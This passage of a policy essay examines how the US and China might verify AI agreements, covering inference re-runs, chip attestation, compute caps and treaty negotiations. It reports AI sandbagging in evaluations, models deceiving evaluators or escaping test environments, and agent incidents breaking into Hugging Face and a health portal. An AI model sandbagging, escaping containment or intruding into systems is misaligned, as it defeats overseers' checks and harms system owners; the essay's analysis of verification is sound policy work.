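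*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes such a system. Devices called network taps would record evidence of what the host's chips were doing, and the re-runs would happen on machines with no outside connection to help keep the weights secret. Zero-knowledge proofs remain a second option in case they mature enough to be a better choice.

Re-running a model honestly doesn't always reproduce its original output, because computers round their results and the order of a calculation affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. An AI chip may change the order depending on how many requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment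 in which a large model received the same input 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and gave 80 different answers.

Developers can remove much of this noise. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that the popular serving systems vLLM and SGLang have adopted methods that make results repeatable. If the host and the inspectors use the same chips and software, they may be able to require an exact match. But rival states might not agree to use the same equipment, so a test that tolerates small differences is useful.

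Karvonen and colleagues designed such a test. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the software adds random numbers to the scores before choosing the highest. If the host shares the seed for these numbers, inspectors can add the same ones. Suppose "red" has a score of 2.0 and "blue" has 1.9, and the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.5. The totals are 2.3 and 2.4, so the software should choose "blue". A rounding error of 0.01 wouldn't change that. If "red" appears in the log instead, the test records a gap of 0.1. One such gap might be harmless, but repeated gaps of similar size would be suspicious.

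In experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, so a 300-token answer from an honest host would typically contain no more than about six mismatches. The test could also detect when a host had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each. Given 300 tokens from the original model and 300 from the compressed one, it would give the compressed model a higher suspicion score over 99.9 percent of the time. It was less able to detect a slight change in the amount of randomness used to choose tokens when the host and inspectors used different chips. Re-running an answer is often three to five times faster than generating it, because inspectors already have the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once.

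Inspectors need surprisingly few checks to detect common violations. If 1 percent of logged jobs break the rules and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they catch at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95, or about 95 percent.

The answer is almost the same whether the log contains a hundred thousand jobs or a hundred million. The calculation assumes that checking a job that breaks the rules always reveals the violation. If each check detects a violation only 80 percent of the time, the chance of detection falls to about 91 percent.

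Rare violations are much harder to find. If one job in 1,000 breaks the rules, 300 checks have only a 26 percent chance of finding one, and it takes about 3,000 checks to reach 95 percent. If the host hides a single forbidden job among a million, 300 checks will almost certainly miss it. That job might be a huge training run, so inspectors would do better to sample hours of chip time instead of jobs. A forbidden run that uses 1 percent of the logged chip time would then have a 95 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 300 hours.

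These checks don't cover work the host never logged, such as training in a hidden data centre. Even in a declared data centre, inspectors would need to compare the log with the network records and the number of chips to see whether the log omits a significant amount of work.

Both states also have to trust the machines that do the re-running. The host must be confident that they won't leak its weights, and the inspectors must be confident that they report the true result. Harack and colleagues suggest using a data centre, possibly on neutral ground, whose hardware and software both sides verify before any weights arrive. Building it would be a substantial political and engineering project, but it looks easier than producing a zero-knowledge proof for every answer from a very large model.

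### Statements signed by chips

With attestation, the chip itself reports what it is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip, and the chip hashes the software and weights as it loads them. An inspector sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs a statement containing the hashes and that number, which shows that the statement isn't an old one. The inspector uses the manufacturer's public key to check the signature and then compares the hashes with those of the approved software and weights.

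This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof because the model runs almost normally. But Xia and colleagues note that the inspector must trust the hardware vendor and the quality of its secure design. A signature proves only that someone used the chip's key. If the chip has a design flaw or someone has extracted the key, a false statement can have a valid signature. The bug Claude found in Caliptra, a component that checks a chip's software before it starts, shows that the parts meant to establish trust can also have flaws.

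A host state also has the chips in its own building and may have years to study them. China might fear a hidden weakness in a chip designed by an American company, and the United States would have the same fear about a Chinese one. Whichever state inspects would be relying on a vendor that one of the two governments might be able to influence.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious design, based on an idea of Dalrymple's. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround an AI chip and a second "guarantee processor" that would check how the chip was used. This processor might verify the chip's approximate location, measure the total computing used to train a model, or let two parties test a model without revealing its weights or their questions. It could also enforce rules, for example by encrypting weights before they leave the device so that only certain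 other devices could read them.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes options ranging from building the mechanism into new chips to retrofitting existing ones or changing only their software. Retrofitting matters because states already own many chips without the mechanism, but an agreement would probably still need separate rules for chips left unmodified.

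*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers how rivals might trust the same device. They could examine an existing design, develop one together or use redundant designs. For example, each state might supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would run a job only if both processors approved it. This would protect each side from a flaw the other had planted, but not from one they had both missed. Inspectors would also have to check that the manufactured chips matched the design.

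These guarantee devices are still proposals, and there is much less evidence for them than for the other methods. Researchers have measured proving times for zero-knowledge systems, and Karvonen and colleagues have released working code, but there is no comparable public record of a guarantee device surviving attacks by a well-funded state. According to the proposal, early versions may have to compromise on security and support only simple rules. In *Expert Survey*, specialists rated confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using them, as highly important, but they didn't expect $10 million over two years to bring significant progress.

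Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about the longer term, judging that states couldn't verify rules about data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their plan uses separate, narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres, which may be easier for both sides to inspect than a modern AI chip. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) likewise treat security features in chips and separate monitoring devices as largely independent approaches. Using both makes sense because a flaw in one wouldn't necessarily affect the other.

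### Facts about a computation

Even if all these methods worked perfectly, they would prove only which calculation produced an answer, not that the answer was safe. Similarly, a proof of training can show that a developer followed the declared procedure on the declared data, but that procedure could still produce a dangerous model.

This makes it important to choose the claim carefully. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments could turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. Amodo, a group that builds verification tools, gives a good example in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the claim that the model running on certain chips is a specific one that has passed certain tests. A fingerprint, together with one of the methods above, could establish that it is the same model, but whether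 passing the tests means the model is safe depends on the tests.

The fingerprint of the weights also stays the same if an operator turns a certified model into an agent, so a host would have to fingerprint and log the model's instructions and any connecting software too. The *system overview* proposal would partly address this by letting inspectors check that a host runs only approved models and surrounding software, and doesn't put them to forbidden uses. Approved software can have its own fingerprint, but someone still has to define forbidden uses and decide whether, for example, a particular conversation about chemistry is one.

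## What international agreements would have to check

Whether inspectors need a proof about an AI system's behaviour depends on what states have promised. To check a limit on the size of training runs, inspectors have to count chips and computing time. But if states promise that no model will help anyone make a nerve agent, inspectors need to know what every running model would do with every request. Most policy analyses concentrate on chips and computing time, largely because nobody yet knows how to check a promise about behaviour.

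### Agreements that states could check

The Oxford-led study by Harack and colleagues, from July 2025, examines five types of agreement. States could transfer knowledge, transfer resources such as chips, pool resources in a joint project, prepare together for emergencies, or regulate how they develop and use AI.

The study deliberately assumes four conditions that make checking hard. It assumes that developers can train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors can't look only at the large ones. It also assumes that better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve, that intelligence agencies and armed forces use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to regulate even that work in detail. A method that works under all four conditions should also work under easier ones.

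Even so, Harack and colleagues think states could verify some agreements today. Joint institutions usually give their members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the shared resources. States could also share chips, or knowledge of AI risks, if the sender can accept that the receiver might misuse them. Verifying rules about computing in data centres would take up to five years of serious preparation. Even after five years, they rate verification as only "maybe" possible for a system that detects AI emergencies, and as limited for AI-enabled weapons. Their ratings are worse for agreements about what a computer does with something than for agreements about who owns it.

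Satellites and spies can reveal the rough scale of a rival's data centres and power supply, but not reliably what the computers are calculating, so checking that requires the host state's cooperation. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about this partly because cryptography already lets strangers verify each other on the internet. The comparison is imperfect because a bank and its customer both want their connection to be secure, while a state that breaks a treaty wants the check on its own machines to fail.

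The study's favourable rating for data centres doesn't depend on a proof that any model behaves well.

### A draft that limits training

The most detailed draft agreement does not rely on guarantees about AI behaviour. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI much smarter than people. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation behind *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

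Their draft measures training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations:

- The coalition would prohibit any run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need its approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would need neither.

The limit is strict. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, at about four times the prohibited level.

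To enforce the limits, governments would find existing AI chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and would track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common data-centre chip, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to these sites, and would start by checking whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. People could keep using existing models without anyone having to prove them safe.

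To enforce the upper limit of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for almost all of a state's chips. If each chip does about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a permitted cluster of 16 would need about four years to reach that limit, so it poses little threat to it, though it could pass the lower limit in two weeks. A hidden cluster of 64 chips, which would cost about $2 million at the price in the paper, could complete a prohibited run in a year. If inspectors could account for only 97 percent of a state's 100,000 chips, the missing 3,000 could do it in eight days. A state that wants to rely on this limit therefore needs either an extremely good inventory or a reason to think that a run just above the limit wouldn't matter much.

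Scher and colleagues also want to use legal bans and a mixture of checks to stop research that would lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Research is harder to police than training, because a new algorithm can fit on a few pages and be invented without a special building. Much of the evidence would probably have to come from people. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protections as a verification mechanism for this reason, alongside audit trails and chips that attest to what a developer did. It adds that developers' reports on their own systems can't replace outside checks.

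Scher and colleagues chose limits on training because they don't expect anyone to be able to guarantee AI behaviour in time. They argue that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make advanced AI reliably share human values, and that people can still easily get leading models to produce outputs that developers try to prevent. They believe their proposal would work technically if states adopted it today, but concede that new training methods could weaken it and that the political will to adopt it doesn't exist.

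### Compute as a stand-in for safety

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same substitution. It says an ideal agreement might let states develop or deploy a dangerous AI system only after international approval of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper says this is difficult to discuss while AI safety is so poorly understood, so it uses limits on training compute as a proxy.

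*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten methods for detecting two violations, unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres. None of the ten would show an inspector how a model behaves. The paper sorts them by how much they require of the suspect, from methods that need little or no access, to methods that need the suspect's permission, to rules about the hardware itself.

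In a November 2026 paper on the United States and China, Shih and colleagues divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they present as complementary. For a rule about training data, for example, auditors might read a developer's records, a zero-knowledge proof might show that the training used only declared data, and a device on the network cables might record the data entering the building. The zero-knowledge proof would cover only the calculation, so governments should ask what has been proved when a method is called "proof-based verification".

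Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, more testing and more contact with public authorities and companies. Their caution is more persuasive because they wrote the paper to encourage cooperation.

### Five possible commitments

The table compares promises that states might make. A "behavioural guarantee" is a proof about what a model will do, or a proved bound on the probability that it will do something.

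| Commitment | Does it need a behavioural guarantee? | Evidence available today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every training run below a compute cap | No | Chip sales, power use, satellite images, inspections and whistleblowers | A nearly complete count of chips, monitoring devices both sides trust, and a cap that keeps up with better algorithms |
| Declare large training runs in advance | No | The same, plus developers' own records | A reliable way to tell training from other work, and to find runs that nobody declared |
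| Run only approved models | Not to identify the model, but yes if approval is supposed to mean the model is safe | Fingerprints of weights, re-runs of sampled jobs, and zero-knowledge proofs for smaller models | Complete logs, trusted machines for the re-runs, and an agreed basis for approval |
| Prevent dangerous assistance | Yes | Tests on sampled requests, experts' attempts to defeat safeguards, and proofs about small classifiers that screen requests | A definition of dangerous assistance, and a bound that covers requests nobody tested |
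| Prevent loss of control | Yes | Tests, reports of incidents, and proofs about software that restricts what a model can reach | A definition of control, and a way to predict what agents will do on other people's computers |

Declaring large training runs is the least demanding option for a state, because it can still train whatever it likes. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, discusses requiring states to declare runs above a threshold and have them monitored. Both sides might want this if they expect AI development to continue and fear being surprised. But the article's argument depends on neither side expecting a small lead to bring a lasting monopoly. A government that thought a six-month lead would decide the contest would have a strong reason to hide its largest run, even with better proofs.

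Loss of control has become less hypothetical. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in July 2026, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. These incidents show that containment can fail, but a year without any would be poor evidence that failure is impossible.

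States can sometimes replace a promise about an outcome with a promise about a precaution. For example, they could promise that agents reach the internet only through a firewall that has a machine-checked proof and records every connection, rather than promise that no agent will ever escape. Engineers can already prove properties of such software. This promise is weaker, because an agent could do harm through a connection that the firewall allows, but inspectors would have something definite to check.

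### What a treaty could cite

A treaty that relied on a behavioural guarantee would first need a specification that both states accept. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that AI shouldn't launch major military operations without human involvement. But as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much involvement is enough. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of 200 targets is involved in some sense. Mathematicians could prove that the software always waits for the officer to press a button, but the proof wouldn't show that the officer had made a decision.

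The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* reports that a Chinese framework names risks that also concern American developers: models deceiving their evaluators, escaping from test environments and improving themselves. That framework is guidance rather than law, and these shared concerns fall far short of a shared threshold. A specification of dangerous assistance would also be sensitive, since a precise list of forbidden weapons knowledge would help anyone trying to build the weapon.

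The states would also need a tool they both trust. This is fairly easy for a formal proof, because each side can write its own proof checker. It is much harder for a test, because the result depends on who chose the questions and whether the model showed what it could do. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly, among the open problems in evaluating models. A host state might even train its model to sandbag. Harack and colleagues recommend open test infrastructure with secret questions, so that the host can't prepare its model for them. But a host whose model fails can claim the questions were unfair, and the inspectors can't refute this without revealing them.

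The guarantee would also have to cover updates and agents. A treaty could require each certificate to cover a system's weights, standing instructions and list of permitted tools, and require a new check whenever any of these changed. This would be burdensome, because adding a web browser would cancel the certificate, and a developer that updated its system weekly would need 52 certificates a year. States would probably demand an exception for urgent security repairs, which a dishonest party could abuse.

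A government would want to know how often a check is wrong before accusing anyone. Suppose two states carry out 200 checks a year in total, and each check wrongly fails a compliant model 2 percent of the time. That would produce about four false accusations a year. If a violation requires two failures in independent tests, the rate falls to 0.04 percent, or about one false accusation every 12 years. But if each test catches 90 percent of dangerous models, requiring a model to fail both lowers the catch rate to 81 percent. These figures are also wrong if the tests share a blind spot. For large language models, nobody yet has trustworthy error rates for this calculation, particularly when the developer may be hiding the behaviour.

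Finally, the treaty has to specify what happens after a failed check. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a workable pact would set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and wouldn't require the two countries to trust each other. For example, the operator might have to suspend the model within a day while a neutral laboratory repeated the test. Because a missing proof is weak evidence of cheating, the only penalty for one could be to bar the developer from running the model. A state could then fail a check without causing a diplomatic crisis.

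### Three inspections or seven

A government can't decide whether to sign an agreement from the error rate alone, even if the rate is good. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union faced this problem in their negotiations for a ban on all nuclear tests, which began in 1958. Seismographs could detect many underground explosions but couldn't always distinguish a small one from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In 1960 they asked for 20 visits a year, and by early 1963 they had reduced this to seven. The Soviet Union, which suspected that inspectors would be spies, offered no more than three.

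No calculation could have shown that seven visits a year was the right number. Suppose there were 100 unexplained tremors in a year and five were secret tests. If inspectors chose tremors at random, three visits would have a 14 percent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 31 percent chance. Even 20 visits would miss all five tests in about a third of years. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but some doubt would always remain. How much doubt was tolerable depended on how much damage a few small secret tests could do, what else the inspectors might see, and what the US Senate would accept. Physicists could help estimate the damage, but politicians had to weigh all three considerations.

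The negotiators never settled their differences, so in August 1963 the three governments banned only the tests they could detect without entering each other's territory, which were those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left underground testing legal and carried out hundreds more underground tests. A partial agreement on AI could similarly restrict large training runs in data centres that inspectors can find, without covering what the models do.

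*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) draws on nuclear agreements more generally and argues that preparation could reduce the problems of verifying AI development to a level that arms controllers have handled before. One preparation it recommends is building an incomplete system early, with the legal authority and precedents to close its gaps quickly if governments later become willing. However, the paper focuses on chips, and the nuclear comparison is less encouraging for verifying behaviour, because an underground explosion unavoidably shakes the ground, while a model's dangerous ability can stay hidden until someone prompts the model to use it.

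### Relying on chips now or paying for proofs

One view is that agreements should rely on compute and inspections now. Chips are physical, expensive and made by few companies, so inspectors can start before anyone defines harm. Scher and colleagues warn that if countries wait, a robust agreement may become impossible as chips spread, more suppliers appear and AI speeds up its own development.

This position uses compute as a proxy for danger, but the relationship between the two changes. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would match one of 8 × 10^24 today, twice what DeepSeek-R1 took. States would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would require inspectors to monitor more small clusters. A cap also stops useful models along with dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues accept these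 drawbacks, and the loss of America's lead, because they consider the alternative far worse. A government that thinks catastrophe is much less likely could reasonably disagree.

The other position is that governments should fund proof-based methods now so that later agreements can promise more. There is some historical precedent for this. Harack and colleagues write that new ways of verifying missiles gave negotiators more options towards the end of the Cold War, and eventually made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. IFP, an American policy institute, makes a similar case for AI. It wants the United States to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures, and it wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical capacity together. It notes that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build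 the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination.

These arguments are about verification in general, and they support some proofs better than others. More funding could plausibly produce verified inspection software, faster zero-knowledge proofs and monitoring devices that have survived serious attacks, because researchers already know what these should do. It is less clear that funding would produce a proof that a model never gives dangerous assistance, since a shortage of researchers isn't the main cause of the specification gap. Governments could also help by deciding what they want to check. Amodo says it needs guidance from governments and companies on which claims matter most, because some verification tools can check only one claim.

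The two positions conflict more over timing than money. ARIA's programme costs £59 million, much less than large data centres cost, so a government could easily pay for research while it negotiated a cap. But politicians might use the prospect of a better guarantee as a reason to put off the checks that already exist. A treaty could reduce this risk by starting with a compute cap and later allowing exceptions for systems with a certificate that both sides accept. If no such certificate were ever produced, the cap would remain in force. This seems better than a treaty that promises safe behaviour from the start but has no way to check it.

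### Where the talks stand

No agreement between the United States and China yet requires anything this demanding. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). They haven't settled on a name for the talks. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while Beijing refers simply to AI.

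The channel would carry warnings but wouldn't verify anything. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. One likely trigger for an alert is an agent that broke into websites in the other country. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements hadn't specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

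The US and Chinese governments also lack some of the institutions they would need. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* ("How the two superpowers will tame AI") notes that no US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents, and that the main American testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. In China, several agencies share oversight of AI, and many of the best technical experts work at institutes with no power to demand access to a company's models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* therefore expects the process to take at least one to two years and to produce a flexible set of technical and political channels instead of a single arms control treaty.

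Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could be a modest start on a shared specification. After the meeting, Bessent announced the understanding about human involvement in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding is a promise about how armed forces use AI, and Harack and colleagues expect verification in that area to stay limited even after five years of work.

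The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology. When asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes him to show why a deal needs verification. His answer suggests that better checks could make some agreements more attractive, though they wouldn't help if either side preferred to race.

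In the United States, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Delo adds that it doesn't oblige companies to notify regulators of problems. When officials met the companies on 3 December, they set some dates (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). By 31 December, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and should announce a process for ensuring that the models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have had independent board committees review compliance.

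Keeping models out of systems they shouldn't enter is a behavioural goal, similar to the promise to prevent loss of control. The accord lets the companies set the standard and hire the auditors. That may improve their practices, but it gives China little reason to trust the results. Chinese companies haven't signed the accord. Trump and Xi are expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
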